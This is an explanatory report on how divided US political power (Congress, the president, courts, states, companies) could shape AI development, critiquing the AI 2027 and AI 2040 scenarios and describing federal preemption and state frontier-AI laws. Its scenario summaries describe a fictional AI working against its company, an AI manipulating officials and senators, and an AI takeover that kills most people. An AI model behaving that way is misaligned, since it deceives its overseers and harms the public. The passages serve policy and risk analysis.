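# US domestic fragmentation as a driver of AI futures

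## AI scenarios and how power over AI is divided in the United States

An AI scenario is a concrete story of how artificial intelligence and the societies that build and use it could develop over some years. Governments, research institutes and forecasters write scenarios to explore possibilities or test policies, and only some are also predictions. Several of the best known, including AI 2027 and AI 2040, largely give the United States a single strategy, such as staying ahead of China or making a deal with it. In practice, companies, Congress, the president, the courts and fifty states each hold some power over American AI, and they often overrule or bypass one another. Such scenarios mostly leave out how much these conflicts could change the speed, location, control and regulation of advanced AI.

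### Scenarios and drivers

A driver is a factor whose value affects a scenario's outcome. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious candidate, since a country that can buy them freely and one that cannot will probably develop different AI industries. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, explains how to sort drivers on a grid by how important they are and how certain their outcomes are. Important drivers with certain outcomes are "predetermined elements", which every scenario should include. Important drivers with uncertain outcomes are "critical uncertainties", on which the scenarios should differ. The team tracks or sets aside the rest.

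The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses the scenario method to build five stories about AI from six critical uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow, how widely access to models spreads, how secure the systems are, how broadly people adopt them, how many jobs they displace, and how far nations cooperate. In the original 2023 exercise, five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 uncertainties do not include conflict inside the United States, and the one on cooperation treats each nation as a single unit. The report does include, as background, the shift in American policy from putting safety first to putting growth first, which came with a new president.

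RAND's earlier *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorts its scenarios by who controls the technology. In one, American companies lead and the government barely regulates them. In another, the government takes over AI development. Neither scenario includes Congress refusing funding or a governor going to court.

### Unitary actors and domestic fragmentation

Both RAND stories treat the American government as a unitary actor, a state with one decision-maker and one set of goals. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) explains that analysts who make this assumption also suppose that the nation sees one set of alternatives and makes one estimate of what each would bring. He thought this shorthand was useful for many purposes, but objected that it hides the fact that large organizations and rival officials make policy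 between them.

Domestic fragmentation means that American institutions or groups often block, reverse or bypass one another's decisions. For example, a president might order safety tests for AI models, a judge suspend the order, a state write its own tests, and the next president revoke whatever is left.

Polarization, the growing distance or hostility between the two parties and their voters, is one cause of fragmentation. A polarized country can still act decisively when one party controls enough of the government. Republicans passed the 2017 tax law without a Democratic vote in either chamber, and it took effect on schedule. Fragmentation can also occur when the parties cooperate. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill together that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan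 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The conflict there was between Congress and the states.

In a fragmented United States, courts still hear cases, agencies still collect taxes and people mostly obey orders, but valid orders conflict or do not last. This differs from ordinary disagreement, which ends in a decision that the losers accept, as when senators argue over how strict a test should be, vote in committee and move on. It is also far less extreme than state collapse, as in Somalia after 1991, when no national body could enforce a decision across the country.

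### Who controls what

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman criticizes the AI 2040 scenario and lists the holders of power in the United States. In the scenario's main plan, an alarmed president quickly compels the leading laboratories to cooperate, reorganizes national computing power and commits the country to a ten-year agreement with China. Friedman objects that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". The table below shows the division of powers he has in mind and what each body needs from the others.

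| Who | What they control | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | The models, most of the data centers, and the choice of what to train and when to release it | Chips, land, electricity, permits |
| Congress | Federal statutes and federal spending | The president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto; agencies to carry out the law |
| The president | Federal agencies, executive orders (written instructions to those agencies), export controls on advanced chips | Statutes that grant the power, and money from Congress |
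| Federal courts | Rulings that suspend or strike down statutes, orders and agency rules | A party with standing to sue, and officials who comply |
| States and localities | Zoning, building permits, much electricity regulation, consumer-protection law | Whatever room federal law leaves them |
| The Senate | Consent to treaties, by two-thirds of the senators present | A president who negotiates the treaty and then ratifies it |

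No one in the table can command all the others. The president comes closest, and has authority over some private companies through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defense. But the government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build, as the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article republished by the site Kritik Bakış. Friedman adds that a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks, and that fear does not give it a general capacity to act. On his account, the United States has strong legal institutions, private expertise and capital markets, but is much less able than China to direct firms and physical construction at speed. The powers he lists are constitutional fact, but his essay offers little evidence of how often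 each body uses its power to block.

### Allison's three models and Putnam's two-level game

Allison tested the unitary assumption on the case that suits it best, a small group of leaders facing possible nuclear war. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Under the rational actor model, which Allison called the rational policy model, an analyst explains the blockade by naming the national goal it served and showing that it served that goal better than the alternatives.

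In the organizational process model, leaders can choose only among things that large organizations already know how to do, and those organizations describe the choices. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of an air strike confined to the missile sites. The Air Force said it could promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness, and its plan called for as many as 500 sorties because its estimators had classed the missiles as mobile and thought they would have to bomb widely. In the second week, civilian experts looked again and found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. He also told the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think. Allison inferred from the position of the first boarding that the Navy's ships had stayed on their original arc 500 miles out, though he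 admitted that this was somewhat speculative.

Under the third model, which Allison called bureaucratic politics, the people at the top do not agree either. They hold different jobs, see different parts of the problem and bargain, often producing a result that none of them intended. Allison compared the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen, who naturally assumes that one player is following a plan. After several games, the moves might make better sense if several people with different aims shared the pieces, so that the one controlling a rook gave up a knight to improve the rook's position.

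Allison wrote only about foreign affairs, and most of his players work for the president, though members of Congress, the press and interest groups occasionally join in. Most of the people who can stop an AI policy do not work for the president. Applying the models to AI therefore stretches them, but it also makes the unitary assumption look even weaker. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work, the historian Barton Bernstein concluded that the book neither explained the crisis nor fixed the conceptual problems of the first edition. The models are perhaps safest as a source of questions, such as whose routines produced the options and who bargained over the choice.

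Robert Putnam, another political scientist, applied the argument to diplomacy. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a two-level game in which a national leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. Any agreement abroad needs domestic "ratification", which for Putnam includes every kind of necessary approval, from a Senate vote to the cooperation of labor unions. The win-set is the set of all agreements that would pass at home, and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, including what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader signs in good faith and then cannot deliver. It also strengthens the leader's bargaining position, since the leader can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept the other side's terms.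 American treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block one.

Division at home can also make a deal easier. In Putnam's example, 45 percent of the people whose approval counts like deal A but would rather have no deal than deal B, another 45 percent like B but would rather have no deal than A, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator has two agreements to offer. If the 90 percent all accepted only A, B would fail by 90 to 10 and the negotiator would have one.

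Putnam's historical case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil, a promise he kept. Some of his officials wanted this but had been losing the argument in Washington, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press them harder. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses new archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's framework.

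### One safety test and everyone who could stop it

One possible rule would bar companies from releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, until it passes a government safety test.

AI companies control their models, so the decision about testing starts with them. They can run tests voluntarily, lobby against a mandate or ask for one. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). The request does not bind its rivals, and a company that favors testing in principle can still dispute who runs the test and what counts as passing.

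Congress then has to settle on one text, and in the second half of 2026 its members produced a great many:

- In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).
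- In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal testing role, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described.
- On November 19 two House Democrats and a Republican announced the outline of another bill in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

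*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills as of December 4. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills agree on much of the substance but are still some way from becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If Congress does create a testing regulator but funds it poorly, a short-staffed office will either delay every model or approve them with little scrutiny.

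The president can sign a bill, veto it, or act without it. Hashim and colleagues say that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does, because it would require approval before any advanced model is released. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Executive action is much faster than legislation but easier to undo, since a later president can revoke an executive order.

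Officials must then turn the requirement into a test, and Allison's questions about organizations apply to this step. Staff will tend to start from the tests they already know how to run, whether or not those catch the danger that worried Congress. If Lieu's bill and one of the Commerce bills both passed, two departments would hold power over the same model. In 1962 a quarrel over which organization should control spy flights delayed a crucial flight over Cuba by ten days, even though officials already suspected the missiles were there.

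A company that fails the test can sue, and might argue that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, ignored evidence or restricted speech. A judge can suspend the rule while the case proceeds. For a developer in a fast-moving market, a suspension of several months may be worth as much as a final victory. States cannot veto a federal statute, but they can challenge it in court, refuse to let their officials enforce it, or impose a stricter test. Whether they can impose a stricter test depends on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

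The test would still apply only to models on the American market. To hold Chinese laboratories to the same standard, a president would need an agreement with Beijing. If that agreement were a treaty, 34 senators could defeat it.

### When division matters and when it is noise

A decision can be blocked at any of these points, but domestic division is a driver only if it changes the course of AI. Otherwise, it may just add delay and uproar to a course that technology and money have already set. One way to test this is to hold technology, investment and foreign rivals fixed, change only who wins the domestic fight, and ask whether advanced AI arrives at a different speed, in a different place, under different control or under different rules. If little changes, the fight belongs in the lower half of the toolkit's grid, however much attention it received.

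There is a reasonable case that political division in the United States has little effect on the course of AI development. American policy reversed between 2023 and 2025, yet over much the same period the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending, according to the Government Office for Science's report. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a trend that continued through a change of president. Requiring tests before release also does not restrict training, and a company could keep using an unreleased model internally, including for AI research.

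That evidence is limited because the reversal involved only a small part of the powers in the table. Neither administration in those years tried to stop a training run or required a license for one. The three December bills would go further. A crisis would not necessarily settle matters by uniting the government. Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who expected governments to act as unitary actors but found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they examined.

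Domestic fragmentation probably affects some AI outcomes more than others. The speed of AI development depends heavily on chips, capital and research ideas, which lawsuits and lost votes affect only indirectly. The location of data centers depends on land and electricity, and a county board or state utility commission can reject a particular site. Regulation and control of AI are determined by the decisions that these bodies contest.

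## Scenarios that treat the United States as a single actor

The best-known AI scenarios include American political events such as protests, congressional subpoenas and campaign arguments about AI. Few of these events change the outcome, and those that do usually work through one person or a small committee.

### AI 2027 before the endings divide

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research and heads toward superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. His team wrote a draft by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop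 exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant *AI 2027* as a forecast. In 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that his co-authors' ranged from 2031 to 2035. The team also thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times faster or slower than in the story. They gave odds for what AI can do and when, but not for the protests, hearings and votes in the story.

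Domestic politics first appears in the scenario in late 2026, when 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington, but the protest has no effect on the plot. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows a new model to national security officials and takes care to stay on good terms with the executive branch because that is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". On that assumption, the scenario leaves out Congress, the courts and the states for most of a year. When someone suggests nationalizing the company, the president listens to advisers from the technology industry, who warn against killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, and only adds security requirements to a defense contract.

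The closest the scenario comes to a real fight among powerful Americans is in July 2027, when companies that have fallen behind OpenBrain push for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail because OpenBrain already has enough support from the president. The scenario covers this in two sentences. OpenBrain then releases a cheaper model to the public, and 25 percent of Americans approve of the company, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent are unsure.

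By August the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, but believes the United States will lose catastrophically to China if it slows AI development. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and focuses on the race. Officials tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also draft a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10 percent.

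In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain, which needs no new law, to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after OpenBrain's employees protest, whereas the congressional subpoenas have no effect.

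### Two endings from one vote

The Oversight Committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears about the model.

The story doesn't explain why public pressure on the committee is enough to bring about a slowdown in only one ending. The leak, the backlash and the subpoenas all happen before the vote, so they are the same in both endings, and two members voting the other way would turn one result into the other. Public opinion seems to matter a great deal because the results are so different. Nearly everyone dies in one ending, while in the other humans survive and the AI obeys some of them. The team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the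 slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

Domestic opposition soon disappears after the vote to continue. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by evidence that his own AI is also unsafe, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that he shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees. The next model, Agent-5, advises cabinet officials and the most powerful members of Congress, trades favors among senators, and manages job losses so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Politics becomes "friendlier and less partisan". The plot runs through 2028 without mentioning a presidential election, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

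The slowdown ending includes more domestic politics. Congress passes Covid-style payments for displaced workers. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which brings its share to the planned 50 percent. According to a side note, this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and a share of control over the merged project. The Act's legal limits never come up because everyone with a strong case has agreed not to sue.

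The scenario also includes the 2028 election. In March the vice president is trailing badly, most voters want AI to stop, and every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. The Oversight Committee could give one candidate the best campaign adviser in the world, but it gives both parties equal access to the AI, partly from principle and partly because a member might leak if it favored one. In July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty between their countries, which raises the vice president's poll numbers, and officials soon start replacing chips under it without a Senate vote. By September he leads by five points. The opposing candidate argues that Congress, not an unelected committee, should control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. The public is "mostly mollified", and he wins easily.

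Those candidates disagree about who should command a superintelligence, arguably the largest question in either ending. If the challenger had won, that power could have moved from a committee to Congress. Instead, the election confirms arrangements the committee has already made.

### AI 2040 and the president's choice

On July 9, 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It begins in a world where superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay it until 2040. The group described the change of purpose in its announcement: "It's what we think should happen, not what will happen".

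Domestic politics leads up to joint regulation with China. In Hamamoto's summary of the plot, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centers under construction cost twice the American military budget. Both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. By this point power over AI is concentrated in the president and a handful of technology executives, according to a summary by the marketing firm SmarterX. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts.

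The deal requires major concessions from Americans. Any company that has bought more than 10,000 top-grade AI chips, worth about $100 million, must declare them. All new training runs stop for a time, and Chinese inspectors enter American data centers. Later the United States builds new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country could easily move to seize them. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its own computing power in those data centers rather than let the other take it. By 2032 fees on computing and robots fund payments of $45,000 a year to every American adult.

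The team did adjust the plan's financial terms to suit American voters. People outside the United States receive an average of only $1,200 in 2032, a gap the scenario's text describes as "a concession to political reality". The team handled inspections less consistently. In Plan C, one of several alternatives to Plan A, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers and the talks fail. In Plan A it lets them in, and neither Congress nor the data centers' owners block the inspections. The main difference between the two plans is what the president wants and will accept.

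The table below compares the alternatives. The time and safety estimates are medians by Eli Lifland, one of the team, who assumes an attempt at each plan starts in early 2029 and says he is not confident in the exact figures. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors. All the numbers in the table come from Hamamoto, a consultant who wrote with AI assistance and has corrected several figures since his first version.

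| Plan | What happens from 2029 | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's program and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
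| C | The leading company slows itself, with no domestic regulation | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at close to full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

A sixth option, Plan S, would halt frontier development indefinitely. All five authors who gave odds thought Plan D the most likely. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo gives a higher figure for Plan A, 5 to 20 percent, but that covers anything resembling it. Kokotajlo has also revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, as he discussed on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare.

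The gap between rows C and C+ roughly measures how much Lifland thinks domestic law matters. Adding regulation to a voluntary slowdown gains about five months and raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by five percentage points. A deal with China adds far more. These are one forecaster's guesses, and he compares regulation that works with no regulation. Each row describes a strategy that the country, or its leading company, adopts and then follows, so a rule that Congress passes, a judge suspends and the next president revives would fall somewhere between C and C+.

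### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

Other scenarios start from global conditions, without specifying who is president. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios with ten endings. It uses morphological analysis, which combines the main uncertainties and drops inconsistent combinations, a method similar to the British government's. It organizes the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or spread among many developers.

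The second axis, the centralization of AI development, comes close to addressing American domestic conflict. A president who merged the leading laboratories would move the world toward centralization, and a court that blocked the merger would keep it where it was. But the axis shows only how concentrated AI development is in each future, not which side won the domestic conflict that led to it.

The Centre for Future Generations also attributes slower progress to practical and financial obstacles rather than to divisions within the United States. Companies need customized systems, security reviews and staff training before they can use AI widely. Geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty make investors cautious, early applications disappoint, and private money for huge training facilities runs out. A county that refuses a building permit could cause the same delay locally, but for a different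 reason and with a different remedy.

### How the race with China became the usual frame

Scenario writers can more easily treat a country as a single actor when it has one opponent, and people in the AI industry have described their work as a race for about a decade. At first, the opponent was another company. In a 2017 email to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". He named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google-owned DeepMind, as the possible dictator.

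Officials and investors increasingly put China in that role. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the United States to win the technology competition with China. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen proposed that America adopt Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

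AI 2027 draws on this language and may have helped spread it. In the slowdown ending, the fictional president picks a strategy named after Andreessen's slogan, and a side note cites Andreessen. Rodriguez and Cox say that Vice President Vance has read the scenario. Its characters also use the race as an argument in domestic disputes, where a company that wants to avoid regulation has an obvious reason to describe its country as one team. Technology companies and intelligence agencies invoke the race when Congress asks questions, and OpenBrain's leaders use it to talk the president out of a treaty that most of the public wants him to pursue.

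Some of the strongest criticism of the AI race also treats the United States as a single actor. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors who put survival first. They conclude from these premises that a race defeats its own purpose, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Only the last of these risks is mainly domestic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four strategic paths, including an American national project that seeks control over AI development worldwide. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every path except one that builds and then uses the ability to halt dangerous AI.

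By 2026 many people in the industry wanted to slow AI development. Hamamoto reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July to support an international effort to pace the technology, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay for pacing the frontier. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of Plan A, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

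The proposals changed what the United States should do but mostly kept treating it as a single actor. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the five ideas he expected readers to take away: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor the world's computing power, threaten that computing power to deter cheating, and expect very fast change anyway. The list doesn't cover how a president would get any of this through Washington.

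### Friedman's objection and the best reply

Friedman had this gap in mind when he wrote that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". His title distinguishes technical legibility from political feasibility. Chips and data centers are legible because inspectors can find and count them, but whether anyone has the authority, staff and money to make American companies submit to inspection is a political matter. Plan A gives its president a popular victory in an election about AI, and Friedman answers, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." He finds the scenario's account of China equally simplified, since it neglects the possibility that AI would concentrate more power in the Communist Party.

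A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that the plot needs political leaders to accept, by 2028, the AI safety community's view that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. Most politicians, the reader noted, treat them as separate subjects. The reader also thought the options left out a government takeover of the companies, which is only partly right, because Plan B merges the major laboratories into one project under the president's control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that the agreement has no real decision procedures. These complaints are all about the same omission. The scenario describes decisions in detail but gives much less attention to how a divided body would reach them.

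*AI 2027* can reasonably defend treating the United States as a single actor as a deliberate simplification. It compares its task to forecasting a third world war, which nobody could do accurately, and notes that the American military still finds it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan. A story that followed every committee and lawsuit would be unreadable and would require a guess about each one. The project also invited others to write branches from wherever they thought the story went wrong, and offered prizes for the best.

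Speed is another part of the explanation. In AI 2027, the rivals push for regulation in July 2027, and the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control comes only five months later. Congress spent the same five months of 2026 writing AI bills, and its three most serious proposals had still not become law in early December. If AI research accelerates as sharply as the team expects, a legislature that needs a year to pass a law may well not matter. Speed weakens the courts far less, because a judge can suspend an executive order within days. That is presumably why the companies have to be kept from suing in the side note about the Defense Production Act.

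AI 2027 also has a stronger reason than Plan A to leave out domestic opposition, because its fast takeoff gives politics little time to respond. Plan A deliberately slows AI development and delays superintelligence until 2040, so it can't assume that opposition would come too late to matter. Its agreement with China would have to outlast the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, while the share of people with jobs falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that people would accept a collapse in employment on this scale, Hamamoto reports. A later section considers whether the deal could last through this.

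The last part of the reply is that Plan A describes what ought to happen. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, is open about this in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, where a "hypothetical wise statesman president" makes the offer to China. He intended the plan as a minimum standard for judging what real politicians propose. A recommendation can reasonably assume that people behave better than they usually do, and the team's odds of 3 to 15 percent already reflect that they probably won't. Friedman's objection then partly explains why the odds are so low.

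It doesn't settle the objection, though, by the team's own standard. They argue that most AI policy proposals fail a test they call "scenario scrutiny", which is whether someone can write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. By that test, a plan in which American companies stop training models should include a lawsuit, a vote on funding and a governor who objects, or at least a reason why none of them stops it.

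The team has since moved somewhat in this direction. On August 5, 2026 it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation and wrote that in reality it may be good to start at home and expand to an international agreement later. Hamamoto lists four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models; minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70 percent) and safety work (perhaps 25 percent); a limit on the capability of the models companies may use to automate AI research; and a cap on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the leading laboratories spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this to something like 10 percent would slow the race considerably. A president might attempt some of this by executive order, but a lasting version would need a statute.

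## The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws

Any federal statute that limits frontier developers has to settle what happens to the state laws that already apply to them. By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and Congress had passed none. Most large AI companies prefer one national rule, while many state legislators in both parties want to keep their own laws. Since 2025 the federal government has tried to override state laws through a bill, an executive order, a lawsuit and an agency statement, but most of those laws still stand.

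### How preemption works

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution itself, federal statutes made under it, and treaties supreme over state law. A judge hearing a preemption claim therefore looks for a valid federal law and then asks what Congress meant it to displace.

In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into a statute that displaces state laws, and the wording of the clause determines how many. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several wordings. A clause displacing state laws "relating to" a subject is very broad because it covers any law with a connection to that subject. The federal law on junk email displaces only state laws that expressly regulate such email, so a judge can mostly decide by reading the state law's text. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have displaced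 state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a phrase that no earlier preemption statute contains.

Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from animals too weak to walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that its ban covered only sales. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, if federal law barred states from regulating how AI models are trained, a state could not avoid that bar by rewriting a training rule as a rule about selling models.

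Under implied preemption, federal law can override state law even if Congress has not written a clause saying so. This happens when federal regulation fills a whole field, as with the safety of nuclear plants, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, if a federal statute ordered developers to keep safety reports secret and a state ordered them to publish those reports, no developer could obey both. Implied preemption claims against state frontier AI laws are currently weak because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety.

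Article VI does not list executive orders among the sources of federal law that override state law. An executive order can affect state law only through a power that a statute or the Constitution already gives the president. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

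The order instead directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states, and each kind of pressure has limits:

- **Lawsuits.** The order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Constitution, but a judge decides. One of Trump's complaints in the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.
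- **Funding conditions.** The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. A state can give up the money and keep its law. Courts also generally expect Congress to have authorized the condition.
- **Agency rules.** A regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on something weaker, a policy statement setting out its reading of existing law. Under the proposal, a state law such as Colorado's gives way to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

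These tools can still change what states do, because a legislature that expects a lawsuit and a loss of funds may soften a bill before any court reviews it.

### What the main state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

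New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in the same month as Trump's order, has largely the same structure. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, fines for repeat violations reach $3 million, and large developers must file ownership information with the state. Illinois legislators passed a third law, SB 315, in May 2026. It copies New York's deadline and maximum fine but also requires an independent audit, which the other two laws do not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out these differences.

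These laws are mild partly because the stricter versions failed. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, and California legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final law included it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that stricter approaches failed to win support, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

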